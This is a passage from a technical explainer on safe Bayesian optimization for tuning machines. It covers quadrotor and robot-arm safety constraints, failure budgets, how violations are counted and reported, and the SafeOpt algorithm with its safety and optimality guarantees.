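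The algorithm started from a time constant of 0.9 and, with the floor as the only constraint, classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Controllers with such low time constants are very aggressive and amplify measurement noise, which can cause a crash. The team aborted the experiment after the first serious crash.

The position error gave no useful warning because a controller can score well on it while close to crashing. It favours controllers that reach the target quickly and does not penalise violent commands. In the journal version of the work, Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the score drops abruptly once the quadrotor crashes, which violates the Gaussian process's smoothness assumptions.

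They then added a safety function for the angular velocity ω, in radians per second:

g₂ = 0.5 − max |ω(t)|

Fast rotation is a precursor here because a badly tuned quadrotor oscillates around its target. The limit of 0.5 rad/s is about 29 degrees per second. With this constraint, the search stopped expanding before it violated the limit. The algorithm tried higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly shorter time constants and so improved the score while keeping the rotation moderate.

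The quadrotor can hardly make the move with a peak below 0.4 radians per second, so the margin g₂ was typically less than 0.1. The measurement noise assumed in the model had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single reading of 0.1 could easily come from a setting with no margin.

### The circle test

In the next test, the quadrotor followed a point moving around a 1-metre-radius circle at 1 metre per second. The constraints limited root-mean-square tracking error to 0.2 metres and kept the same limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, now around two axes. The initial controller lagged behind the moving point and flew too small a circle. The algorithm improved the tracking considerably and evaluated only settings within both limits.

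The team then raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second, using data from slower flights to find safe settings for faster ones. Any higher speed would have exceeded the tracking-error limit.

Berkenkamp and colleagues call this limit a safety constraint, but they justify it by the need for good tracking. In an empty flight area, a quadrotor that strays 0.25 metres from its path harms nothing. The limit is therefore a performance requirement. The highest speed with acceptable tracking is 1.8 metres per second, but flight may only become dangerous at a higher speed. If the team had treated the limit as a feasibility constraint, the algorithm could have tried a faster circle, missed the target accuracy and learned from the attempt.

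If there were a safety net 0.3 metres outside the circle, the tracking error would matter for safety, but its root-mean-square value would be the wrong measure. If the quadrotor is 0.1 metres off course for 90% of the run and 0.5 metres off for the rest, the root-mean-square error is only 0.18 metres. That is within the 0.2-metre limit, yet the quadrotor may have hit the net. The safety function should use the largest outward deviation: g = 0.3 − max e(t).

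### When a performance floor is enough

A performance floor is defensible when a low score is itself the harm, as in the experiments on rats with spinal cord injuries. It can also work when the score falls well before an accident, as it did with the linear controller. Engineers can look for this early drop in recordings of earlier failures. If the runs just before a crash had normal scores, a floor would not have prevented it.

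A minimum score does not prevent unsafe trials when more dangerous settings score higher. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, for example, that a robot's shortest path may lead close to an obstacle. In such cases the safety function has to be separate from the score, because it must exclude the best-scoring settings.

In medicine there is a stronger case for a floor, because a doctor who tries a new treatment gives up a known alternative. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure. A patient's improvement Y should be no more than a tolerance ω below what the standard treatment would have achieved. Nobody can observe that second figure, since the patient did not receive the standard treatment. The method therefore estimates an upper bound U on it from earlier data:

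g = Y − U + ω

Suppose the new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 11 units. The standard treatment would probably have lowered it by 10, and almost certainly by no more than 12. With a tolerance of 2, g is 11 − 12 + 2 = 1. Using the best guess of 10 would give g = 3 and overstate the margin. The main experiments used a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, so they provide little evidence about how well the estimate would work for patients.

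A relative floor doesn't replace an absolute limit. A drug that lowers blood pressure far too much easily satisfies the formula. Avery and colleagues present the comparison as one of many safety constraints in such a trial. A new controller that outperforms the old one may still overload the gearbox.

### Known, unknown and yes/no constraints

The right treatment of a constraint depends on what the engineers know before the run:

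| Known before the trial | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The value of g for every setting | Gains that theory shows to be unstable | Remove unsafe settings from the search range |
| The limit, but not the value a setting will produce | Peak temperature in a reactor | Model g from the trials |
| Only that the result will be pass or fail | A seal that holds or leaks | Find a continuous precursor, or fit a classifier |
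| How to measure the quantity, but not the limit | Torque on a gearbox of unknown strength | Use a rating, test a spare or learn from crashes |

An algorithm needs no trials to learn constraints that are already known. Stenger and colleagues give analytical stability requirements and simple ranges for each parameter as examples. The quadrotor's positive gains are another example, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say that in practice one would exclude them from the start. An algorithm that has to rediscover a known limit wastes trials near it, and may cross it if the model is wrong.

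A yes/no constraint provides much less information than a measured quantity. If a seal has held in ten trials, the pressure might have been at 40% of its strength or at 99%, and the records would look the same. An algorithm that must not cause any failures will collect only passes, which don't show how close the boundary is. Measuring the pressure behind the seal solves this problem.

In an intermediate case, the sensor gives a proper reading in safe trials but not in unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues represent this with a safety function that equals the measured value when the trial is safe and −1 when it is not. The accelerator behaved this way because the protection system stopped the beam before the computer registered the violation. The −1 marks failure, and its size has no physical meaning. Treating it as an ordinary measurement in a smooth model can distort predictions in the same way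 as a large penalty.

When the threshold is unknown and there is no rating to look up or spare part to test to failure, the highest load the part has already survived is a cautious limit. If the arm has run for years with torque peaks of 38 newton-metres, 38 is a reasonable starting value. But the existing settings already reach that limit, so the search may be unable to move away from them, as can happen when a performance floor is set at the initial score. Some algorithms instead learn the threshold from crashes, which requires a failure budget above zero.

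### Limits that are too strict or too loose

A limit that seems only slightly too low can exclude good settings. For the quadrotor's one-metre move, a limit of 0.4 radians per second would have ruled out almost every setting, while 0.5 left enough room to improve the controller.

A strict limit can also block the path to settings that satisfy it. Suppose three neighbouring settings of the robot arm produce peak torques of 40, 47 and 42 newton-metres, and the third has the best score. With a limit of 45, the third setting is safe, but the algorithm may never reach it because it would have to test the second one first. The first setting is then the best one it can reach safely. A limit of 50 allows all three and still leaves the gearbox a margin of 10 newton-metres.

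A limit that is set too low can stay in place for years, because nobody notices a good setting that the algorithm never tried. One sign of this error is that predicted performance is still rising at the limit, where the search stops. That is a good reason to spend money on better evidence, such as a test of a spare gearbox, but it doesn't show that a higher limit is safe.

Engineers usually learn that a limit is too loose from an accident. Where the harm is irreversible, they should therefore start with a strict limit and relax it only when measurements support the change.

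A poor proxy can be dangerous at any threshold. In the one-metre test, g₂ covered rotation around a single axis, so a quadrotor that drifted slowly into a wall without rotating much would satisfy the constraint throughout. The algorithm will favour a setting that causes this drift if it scores well, because g₂ doesn't measure drift.

The usual remedy is a separate safety function for each hazard. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, used several constraints at once to tune how a self-driving car steers along a planned path. In simulation and on a real test vehicle, the algorithm learned controllers while the car stayed on the track and met all other safety constraints. Safe exploration is still unusual on hardware. Stenger and colleagues found it in 16 of the 110 studies they reviewed.

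### Where the first safe settings come from

The algorithm has no measurements of the safety function before the first trial, so someone has to supply an initial safe set. Newer methods still require one. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for each iteration, but only given at least one starting setting that meets every limit.

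The most direct source is a controller that already runs on the machine. It may perform poorly, but engineers have recordings from which they can calculate g and see how much margin it leaves. At the accelerator, the full-power sessions started from the machine's existing magnet settings, which were fairly close to the best ones. The team ran the first experiments more cautiously, at a beam current of 100 microamperes compared with about 1,930 in production, because lower current reduces losses and leaves more room below the limits. For these runs, they moved the magnets away from their default settings so that the algorithms had something to improve.

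Where no such controller exists, simulation can provide a starting point. *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2022) uses this approach on Cassie, a two-legged robot. Random initial settings could have made the robot fall, damaged it or hurt someone nearby. The researchers first tuned the controller in a detailed simulator, then let the algorithm learn corrections on the real robot, which achieved stable gaits.

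The simulator differs from the machine, so a setting that is safe in simulation may be unsafe in practice. Stenger and colleagues warn against fitting a controller too closely to the simulated dynamics, and describe tests with random variations and worst-case errors. Suppose a setting produces a peak torque of 35 newton-metres in the standard simulation, but 48 when friction and payload are both 20% higher. If the limit is 45, the setting does not belong in the initial safe set.

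Expert knowledge can narrow the choice further. At the accelerator, the algorithm could change each magnet current by at most 2 amperes in either direction, a range the operators typically use. Kirschner and colleagues also recommend plotting the settings the model predicts are safe after the first trial, so that an expert can look for implausible ones and make the model more conservative.

If the initial safe set is wrong, the first trial can break the machine, and no algorithm can prevent that. In the practical version of the method that Berkenkamp and colleagues published in 2016, the safe set always includes the initial settings, along with any others whose lower bounds on every g are at least zero. The algorithm may therefore run an initial setting again even after a bad measurement. If an initial setting produces a negative g, the engineers should stop the search and investigate.

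An initial set can also be safe but badly placed. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that a poorly defined initial set combined with cautious exploration can trap the search in the region around that set. The algorithm then returns the best setting in that region, even if there are better settings elsewhere. Starting points in several regions can help, as long as there is separate evidence that each one is safe.

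That evidence applies only to the conditions under which it was collected. A controller that is safe at 1 metre per second may be unsafe at 1.8, and one that is safe with an empty gripper may overload the arm when the gripper holds a full bottle. For this reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume at least one known safe setting for every operating condition the algorithm encounters. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

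## Setting and counting the unsafe trials allowed

Once engineers have a safety function and a safe starting point, they have to decide how many trials may end with g below zero. If a violation could injure someone, the number is zero. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the milder example of an industrial drill, where a few settings may break a drill bit, but in exchange the algorithm learns to drill faster.

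### Five forms of requirement

Let x₁ to x_T be the settings tried in a search of T trials, and x̂ the setting the algorithm recommends at the end. The bracket [g(xₜ) < 0] equals 1 if trial t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If there are several safety functions, g(x) is the smallest of their values at x.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Only the final setting must be safe | g(x̂) ≥ 0 |
| At most n failures | Σₜ [g(xₜ) < 0] ≤ n |
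| A violation rate of at most α | (1/T) Σₜ [g(xₜ) < 0] ≤ α |
| A total violation size of at most B | Σₜ c(max(0, −g(xₜ))) ≤ B |
| No violation in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ | P(g(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every t) ≥ 1 − δ |

A requirement on the final setting alone suits feasibility constraints, because it places no limit on the search.

The number n is the failure budget. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, instead limit the share of unsafe trials. For a search of fixed length, the two are equivalent. A rate of 10% over 50 trials, for example, allows five failures. If the engineers extend the search to 500 trials, the same rate allows 50 failures, but the budget remains five. A budget therefore suits experiments that use up a stock of spare parts, and a rate suits a production line where each failure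 spoils one item. Over 50 trials, any rate below 2% allows no failures. With noisy measurements of g, nobody can check the rate exactly, so Zhang and colleagues require the limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

A limit on the total size of violations needs a function c that sets how much of the budget each violation uses, given its size. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, tuned a simulated vapour compression system, the kind that cools a building. The refrigerant leaving the compressor had to stay below 331 kelvin, and c was the square of the excess. With a budget of 10, the search could exceed the limit by 1 kelvin ten times, or by 3 kelvin once. An ordinary constrained method exceeded this budget by more than a factor of ten because of large violations in its last few steps.

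This form makes sense only if small violations do little harm. Xu and colleagues say that brief, small violations have limited effects on these systems. But their violation cost is calculated from the steady-state temperature and ignores duration, so a minute at 332 kelvin counts the same as an hour. For a gearbox that breaks at 60 newton-metres, a peak of 61 is as bad as a peak of 70. If every violation counts as 1 whatever its size, the formula reduces to a failure budget.

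Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions behind their confidence bounds, a search with their safe method has no violations with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of searches should contain no violation. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of violations in the other 5%. Reinforcement learning often uses a weaker limit on the average cost over many runs, which allows a very bad run if enough others are good.

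### Choosing a failure budget

A failure budget should depend on how much equipment and time the laboratory can lose. Suppose a robot arm has one gearbox fitted and three in stock. A budget of three leaves a working arm even if every failure destroys a gearbox, but a budget of four may leave no working arm, even if the search finds a good setting. Time can be the tighter limit. If each replacement takes ten days and the project has 25 days left, the budget is at most two.

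Researchers often allow more failures when the consequences are mild. Marco and colleagues allowed 15 failures in 100 trials for a simulated cart-pole. On real hardware, someone would have to reset the platform after a failure. They also allowed five failures in 20 trials when compressing a neural network to under 15 kilobytes. A network that is too large harms nothing, so the size limit was a feasibility constraint with a cap on the number of violations.

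Each grade of failure should have its own budget, for example ten crashes, one breakage and no injuries. A single budget of ten failures, set on the expectation that most will be recoverable crashes, also allows ten broken gearboxes.

Engineers also need a rule for what happens when the budget of failures runs out. Kim and colleagues (2022) end the search at that point. Marco and colleagues only forbid exceeding the budget, so their algorithm continues with cautious trials after the last permitted failure.

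### What the 110 hardware studies used

In their 2026 survey, Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained, limited-budget, safe and crash-constrained problems from the basic formulation, which has no unknown constraints:

| Problem | What the algorithm must achieve | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The best performance within a known range | 57 |
| Constrained | A final setting that satisfies the unknown constraints | 10 |
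| Limited-budget | The same, with a limited number of violations on the way | Included in the 10 |
| Safe | No violation in any trial | 16 |
| Crash-constrained | The best performance, although a failed trial may return no score | 5 |

Three of the five studies with crash constraints are also among the ten with unknown constraints. Many of the remaining studies used other extensions, such as multiple objectives.

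The 57 basic studies were not necessarily unsafe, because the category describes only the problem given to the algorithm and leaves out the equipment around it. Stenger and colleagues cite three of the 57 for how they handled crashes. Two gave each crashed run a fixed penalty, and one used the data recorded before the crash. Engineers may also have excluded unstable settings from the search range, or used a machine too weak to hurt anyone.

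Conversely, a study of safe exploration can contain unsafe trials. One of the 16, on autonomous racing, reported safety violations caused by wrongly chosen parameters in its Gaussian process. The boundaries between categories are also debatable. The survey lists a 2017 quadrotor study under unknown constraints, although Kim and colleagues describe its method as a variant of a safe algorithm. The figures show which formulations researchers chose, but comparing safety would require the number of violations in each study.

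### How small risks add up

Suppose each trial independently has a 2% chance of breaking the machine. The machine survives T trials with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the risk per trial. For a search of 50 trials, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the machine will probably break before the search ends.

To survive 50 trials with a probability of 95%, the risk per trial has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%. A quicker method is to divide the risk allowed for the whole run by the number of trials, which gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) sets the limit for each trial this way. The method works even if the trials are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

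The multiplier β in the confidence bounds determines the risk per trial. If the lower bound on g is zero at some setting, the model gives a 2.3% chance of a violation there with β = 2, and 0.13% with β = 3. Over 50 trials at this risk, the machine would survive with a probability of 32% with β = 2 and 93% with β = 3. A per-trial risk of 0.1% requires a β of about 3.1. If the model is right, the real risk is usually lower than these figures because most trials are further inside the safe set. But Berkenkamp and colleagues confirm that a constant β roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run.

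The risk of an unsafe trial also grows with the number of safety functions. The proton accelerator has 224 monitored signals, so dividing an allowed risk of 0.1% per trial equally among them would give each signal about 0.00045%, which corresponds to a β of 4.4. This is stricter than necessary if the signals tend to rise together, because one bad setting would violate several safety limits at once.

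The same calculation applies after a search has used all its allowed failures. Marco and colleagues' algorithm then accepts only settings that it predicts are at least 99% likely to be safe. If each setting is exactly 99% likely to be safe, the chance of at least one more failure in another 40 trials is 33%.

### What a record without violations shows

Engineers can also start from a record without violations and ask how high the true risk might be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small medical studies in which no patient has had a particular side effect. After n independent, identical cases, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is

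1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 trials without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 9.5%, because a true rate that high would still produce no violations in 30 trials one time in 20. The 2015 quadrotor search completed 30 trials without falling below its performance floor. Even if those trials had been independent and identical, the count alone would be compatible with a violation rate of 9%.

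Confirming a limit of 0.1% by counting violations would require about 3,000 trials without one. A search of 50 trials is far too short for that, so the evidence for such a low risk has to come mainly from the model and the safety margin.

*Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports a violation rate of 0.000 ± 0.000 for three methods, each run five times. The ± 0.000 shows that all five runs gave the same result, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the true rate. If each run counts as one case, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of searches with a violation is 45% for each method.

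The number of relevant trials may be smaller than the total. In drug safety, analysts can calculate a separate limit for a subgroup, such as patients of a certain age, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For a machine, the relevant subgroup is the trials near the safety limit. If only six of the 30 trials were near that limit, the upper limit for those conditions is 39%.

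A record may also show no violations because they went undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Similarly, a torque sensor that misses short peaks can record no violations on a machine that regularly exceeds its limit.

Adaptive search breaks the assumptions behind the formula because the algorithm uses earlier results to choose each setting. Suppose it makes 25 trials in a region with no risk, then five near the boundary with a 20% risk each. It has a 33% chance of finishing all 30 without a violation. If it does, the formula gives an upper limit of 9.5%, although the next trial near the boundary has a 20% risk. An algorithm can also repeat a good setting 20 times, adding 20 safe trials to the record without revealing anything about other settings.

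Trials may also share a cause of failure. Suppose the kernel has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. If it is, every trial has a 40% risk of failure, and otherwise there is no risk. The average risk per trial is 2%, as in the first example, but the chance of no failures in 50 trials is 95% instead of 36%.

To plan a search, Xu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of staying within the violation budget at each step, given all the results so far. Because each probability takes the earlier trials into account, the trials don't need to be independent, and the method works for adaptive search. However, the model must estimate each probability accurately. If it predicts a 0.1% risk of exceeding the budget at every step but the true risk is 2%, the chance of staying within the budget for 50 trials is 36%, not 95%.

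To get stronger evidence, engineers can repeat the search from the beginning and count each search as one case. Thirty searches without a violation would support an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of searches that contain one. At 50 trials per search, this takes 1,500 trials. The result applies only to that machine under similar conditions.

### What counts as one violation

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a trial by the measured value of g or by the underlying value, which is the average over many runs at the same setting. Kim and colleagues (2022) use the noisy measurement, as do Stenger and colleagues in their definition of safe Bayesian optimization. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the underlying value, and so do Zhang and colleagues. If g averages slightly above zero at a setting but a quarter of its measurements fall below zero, 20 runs there contain about five violations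 when judged by the measurements and none when judged by the underlying value.

The better choice depends on where the noise comes from. If the torque varies from run to run, those five runs did exceed the limit, and a good average doesn't protect the gearbox. If the torque is steady and the sensor is inaccurate, the five violations never happened. The count should reflect the actual value during each run, but engineers can rarely observe it directly. They should therefore count every measurement below zero as a violation unless better evidence, such as a second sensor, shows that the measurement was wrong.

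Avery and colleagues report potential and true violations separately. Their algorithm flags a potential violation when, based on the estimated bound, a patient might have done better on the standard treatment. In their tests, which did not involve patients, only a few of the potential violations were true ones.

A single run can break several limits. Marco and colleagues count it as one failure, which makes sense if the budget represents broken machines or manual resets. Xu and colleagues give each constraint its own budget, so a run that breaks two limits counts against both. Separate budgets are more informative when the limits protect different parts.

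Interlock stops need their own total. Marco and colleagues count an emergency stop as a failure because someone has to reset the equipment. If no safety function fell below zero, the stop should count against the crash budget instead. An operator's intervention is harder to classify because nobody knows what would have happened without it. If 50 trials include four interventions and no recorded violations, there could have been from zero to four violations without the interventions. Leaving interventions out makes an algorithm look safer when its operator intervenes quickly.

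The term "near miss" covers two cases. An arm that narrowly misses someone while moving above the speed limit violates the safety constraint, so the trial counts as unsafe. An arm that stays just below the limit does not violate the constraint, but engineers should record the small margin because it may be their only warning.

The following illustrative log covers a 40-trial search on a robot arm, with limits of 50 newton-metres and 0.5 metres per second. The last four columns give the number of violations under each rule.

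| Trial | Event | Actual value, per trial | Measured value, per trial | Measured value, per limit broken | Measured value, per trial, plus stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sensor shows 51 N·m, a more accurate one shows 49 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Arm reaches 53 N·m and 0.6 m/s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 17 | Light barrier stops the arm within both limits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 23 | Operator stops the arm within both limits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
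| 31 | Arm reaches 49.5 N·m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The violation rate is between 2.5% and 10%, depending on the counting rule. If the search ends at the third violation, it ends at trial 11 when every broken limit counts as a violation, and at trial 17 when each stop counts as one. Under the other two rules, the search completes all 40 trials.

### Same count, different severity

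Two learners can have the same number of violations under the same rule and still differ greatly in severity. In this illustrative comparison, each makes 50 trials with a torque limit of 50 newton-metres, on a gearbox that breaks at 60:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak torque in unsafe trials | 51, 51 and 52 N·m | 51, 58 and 66 N·m |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |
| Violation rate | 6% | 6% |
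| Sum of squared excesses | 6 | 321 |
| Damage | None | Broken gearbox |

The sum of squares separates the two learners here, but it can also mislead. Four peaks of 59 would give a sum of 324, slightly more than learner B's total, without breaking the gearbox. The largest violation and a description of the damage are therefore more useful than the sum alone.

### What to report

Published safety figures are difficult to compare even when they look simple. Marco and colleagues tested a standard constrained method on a ten-dimensional test function, allowing 100 trials and ten failures, and reported 15% safe evaluations. The paper defines this figure as a share of the 100 planned trials, but the search stopped when the failure budget ran out, after about 15 safe trials and ten failures. About 40% of the completed trials were therefore unsafe. A reader who took the 15% as a share of completed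 trials would wrongly conclude that 85% were unsafe.

For a violation count to be interpretable, a report has to state:

- each safety function and its threshold, and whether the count uses a warning limit or the limit at which harm occurs
- how the researchers measured g, how often they sampled it, and whether they counted measured or corrected values
- whether the count is of trials, broken limits or time steps
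- how many interlock stops, operator interventions and near misses occurred, and whether the total includes them
- the numbers of planned and completed trials, including any used to find the initial safe set, and how many were near a limit
- how many times the researchers repeated the whole search, and what ended each one
- the largest violation of each limit and any damage or injury

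## Algorithms for when no unsafe trial is acceptable

When no unsafe trial is acceptable, an algorithm needs evidence that a setting is safe before trying it. The upper confidence bound and expected improvement don't use such evidence, because their formulas contain only the model of the score. Suppose two robot arms have returned identical scores so far, but one has a gearbox that breaks at half the torque of the other's. Each rule would choose the same next setting for both arms.

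*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested the upper confidence bound rule on film recommendations, counting a film as unsafe if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, the rule's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. The rule also soon chose unsafe settings in a test on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries.

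The simplest fix is to apply the rule only to settings that the model shows to be safe. Sui and colleagues tried this too, and it made unsafe trials very rare, but on simulated functions the search sometimes got stuck. Settings at the edge of the known safe region had low scores, so the rule did not select them, although a trial there could have shown that better settings further out were safe. A safe algorithm therefore has to run some trials purely to enlarge the safe region.

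### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed, treats a minimum score as the only safety requirement. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to several safety functions that are separate from the score. Their version starts from an initial safe set and a finite list of candidate settings, and repeats five steps:

1. For the score f and each safety function g, calculate the confidence bounds μ − βσ and μ + βσ at every setting. Keep the highest lower bound l and the lowest upper bound u found so far, so that the intervals never widen.
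2. Update the safe set. A setting x′ joins it if, for every safety function, some setting x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0, where L is the Lipschitz constant.
3. Find the possible maximizers. These are the safe settings whose upper bound on f is at least as high as the best lower bound on f in the safe set.
4. Find the possible expanders. These are the safe settings that could add a new setting to the safe set if g turned out to be as high as its upper bound, so that u(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some x′ outside the set.
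5. Among the possible maximizers and expanders, run the setting with the widest interval for f or any g.

When the search ends, the algorithm recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on f.

In this illustrative example, L is 2, the candidates are 0.05 apart, starting at 0.90, and the safe set so far extends to 1.10:

| Setting | Bounds on f | Bounds on g | Possible maximizer | Possible expander | Widest interval |
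|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.48 | No | No | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.18 to 0.38 | Yes | No | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.28 | Yes | No | 0.10 |
| 1.05 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.08 to 0.32 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.30 | Yes | Yes | 0.40 |

The setting 0.90 has the widest interval, but it cannot be the best setting, because its score is at most 0.50 and 1.00 scores at least 0.55. A trial there also cannot enlarge the safe set. Even if g were 0.48 at 0.90, this would show only that settings up to 1.14 are safe, and the next candidate is 1.15. SafeOpt therefore runs 1.10, which could be the best setting and could also enlarge the safe set.

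The last step compares intervals for different quantities, so their units affect the choice. If f is in points and g in newton-metres, the quantity with the larger numbers will dominate. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data, or dividing each interval by the model's prior spread for that quantity.

### An expansion by hand

The safe set in the table comes from the setting 1.00, where the lower bound on g is 0.20. With L = 2, g can fall by at most 0.20 over a distance of 0.10, so every setting up to 1.10 is safe, with no margin at 1.10 itself. Suppose the algorithm then runs 1.10 and the lower bound there rises to 0.12. The safe region then extends by another 0.12 / 2 = 0.06, to 1.16.

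The second step is shorter than the first because a step's length is the lower bound divided by L, and the lower bound falls as the search approaches the boundary. If the bound keeps falling in a straight line, it reaches zero at 1.25. The next two steps then end at about 1.196 and 1.218, and each step is 60% as long as the one before, so the search keeps getting closer to 1.25 without reaching it.

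With a finite list of candidates, the search stops even earlier. At 1.15 the lower bound would be 0.08, which certifies the next 0.04 as safe, but the next candidate in the table is 0.05 away. Candidates spaced 0.02 apart would let the search continue to 1.22.

Noise increases the number of trials needed, because a small margin takes more measurements to confirm. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and β is 2, four trials at one setting narrow the interval to ±0.05, while narrowing it to ±0.01 takes 100, ignoring what neighbouring trials contribute. The search therefore takes shorter steps near the boundary and needs more trials for each step.

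The choice of L has a large effect. With L = 4, the first step would end at 1.05 instead of 1.10. With L = 0.5, it would end at 1.40. If g becomes negative at 1.30, the safe set would then contain unsafe settings before the search had tried anything beyond 1.00.

### What the theorem guarantees

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a theorem about this procedure under four assumptions:

- The initial safe set contains at least one setting, and all its settings are safe.
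- The score and the safety functions satisfy the Lipschitz condition with the constant L that the algorithm uses.
- Each function has a norm of at most B in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This norm measures how complicated a function is by the kernel's standards. A function that changes sharply where the kernel expects smoothness has a large norm.
- The measurement noise averages zero, and large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

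The confidence bounds for trial n then use the multiplier

βₙ = B + 4s √(γ₍ₙ₋₁₎ₘ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where m is the number of functions, including the score, so (n − 1)m is the number of measurements before trial n. The information capacity γ is the most that this many measurements could reveal about the functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true values for all settings, functions and trials at once.

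For example, B = 1, s = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05 give β = 2.5. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises β only to 2.7, but raising B to 5 gives 6.5. An engineer can therefore require a much smaller failure probability with only slightly wider intervals, but a wrong value of B can make the intervals far too narrow. Stenger and colleagues note that these formulas depend on a known or estimated B and on the correct kernel.

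The original 2015 formula, β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(n/δ)) in the same notation, gives much wider intervals. For trial 30 with the first set of numbers, β is about 886. With intervals that wide, it could take thousands of trials to show that a single setting is safe.

The theorem makes two claims, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Safety: g(xₙ) ≥ 0 for every trial n and every safety function.
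- Optimality: after enough trials, the recommended setting scores within ε of the best setting that the search can reach safely.

Safety follows almost directly from the confidence bounds. Suppose every interval contains the true value. The initial settings are safe by assumption. If a new setting x′ joins the safe set because of a setting x, then

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ l(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0

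The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because the lower bound is valid, and the third is the rule for adding a setting to the safe set. The same argument applies each time the set grows, so the set never contains an unsafe setting, and the algorithm runs only settings from this set.

The safety claim would hold even if the algorithm chose among the safe settings at random. The possible maximizers and expanders matter only for optimality. While the safe set stays the same, repeated trials of the most uncertain candidates narrow their intervals until the set grows or the remaining uncertainty falls below ε. The list of candidates is finite, so this process has to end.

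It may take a very long time, however. The theorem gives the number of trials as the smallest n for which

n / (βₙ² γₙₘ) ≥ C(|R| + 1) / ε²

where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²) and |R| is the number of settings the search could reach with perfect measurements. With 100 such settings, ε = 0.1 and the numbers used for β, the result is about 1.1 million trials, even if β and γ stop growing. The 2015 quadrotor search found a good controller in 30. The bound is a worst case, so it says little about whether a budget of 50 trials is enough.

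The practical version of the algorithm avoids using L by checking only each setting's own lower bounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the safety claim still holds with this change, but they could not easily prove that the search still explores everything it can reach.

Another method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps L but replaces B in the safety argument with an assumed limit on the size of the noise. If a measurement of g at 1.00 is 0.22 and the error is never more than 0.02, the true value is at least 0.20, and with L = 2 every setting up to 1.10 is safe. Menn and colleagues used this method to tune a car's steering. L and the noise limit are physical quantities, unlike the abstract B, but the safety claim fails if either is set too low.

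### The safely reachable optimum

The optimality claim concerns only settings that the search can reach from its starting point. Suppose one could measure g to within ε at every setting in a safe set S. The set could then grow to include every x′ for which, for each safety function, some x in S satisfies

g(x) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0

Repeating this until nothing changes gives the largest region that can be shown to be safe from this start. The best setting in that region is the safely reachable optimum.

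For example, a machine might have a dial that runs from 0 to 10. Settings from 1 to 4 are safe and score at most 70. Settings between 4 and 6 break the machine, while those from 6 to 9 are safe and score up to 95. A search that starts at 2 can approach 4 but cannot cross the unsafe settings, so it recommends a setting that scores about 70. This result fully meets the theorem's standard, even though another safe setting scores 95.

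The gap can block the search even if every setting in it is safe. If g falls to 0.01 between the two regions and measurements are accurate only to within 0.02, the search cannot show that the settings in between are safe. More precise measurements would help in this case, but not if the gap contains unsafe settings.

Engineers usually can't tell from the trial data whether they have this problem, because the safe set stops growing whether the search has found the best setting on the whole machine or has stopped at a gap. Simulation can help them find out. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, simulated a robot arm and tested a grid of values for two controller parameters, which would have been too dangerous on hardware. The tests revealed a separate safe region that SafeOpt never reached in 200 trials. SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller, because that controller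 was already close to the best in its own region.

### Learning only about settings that matter

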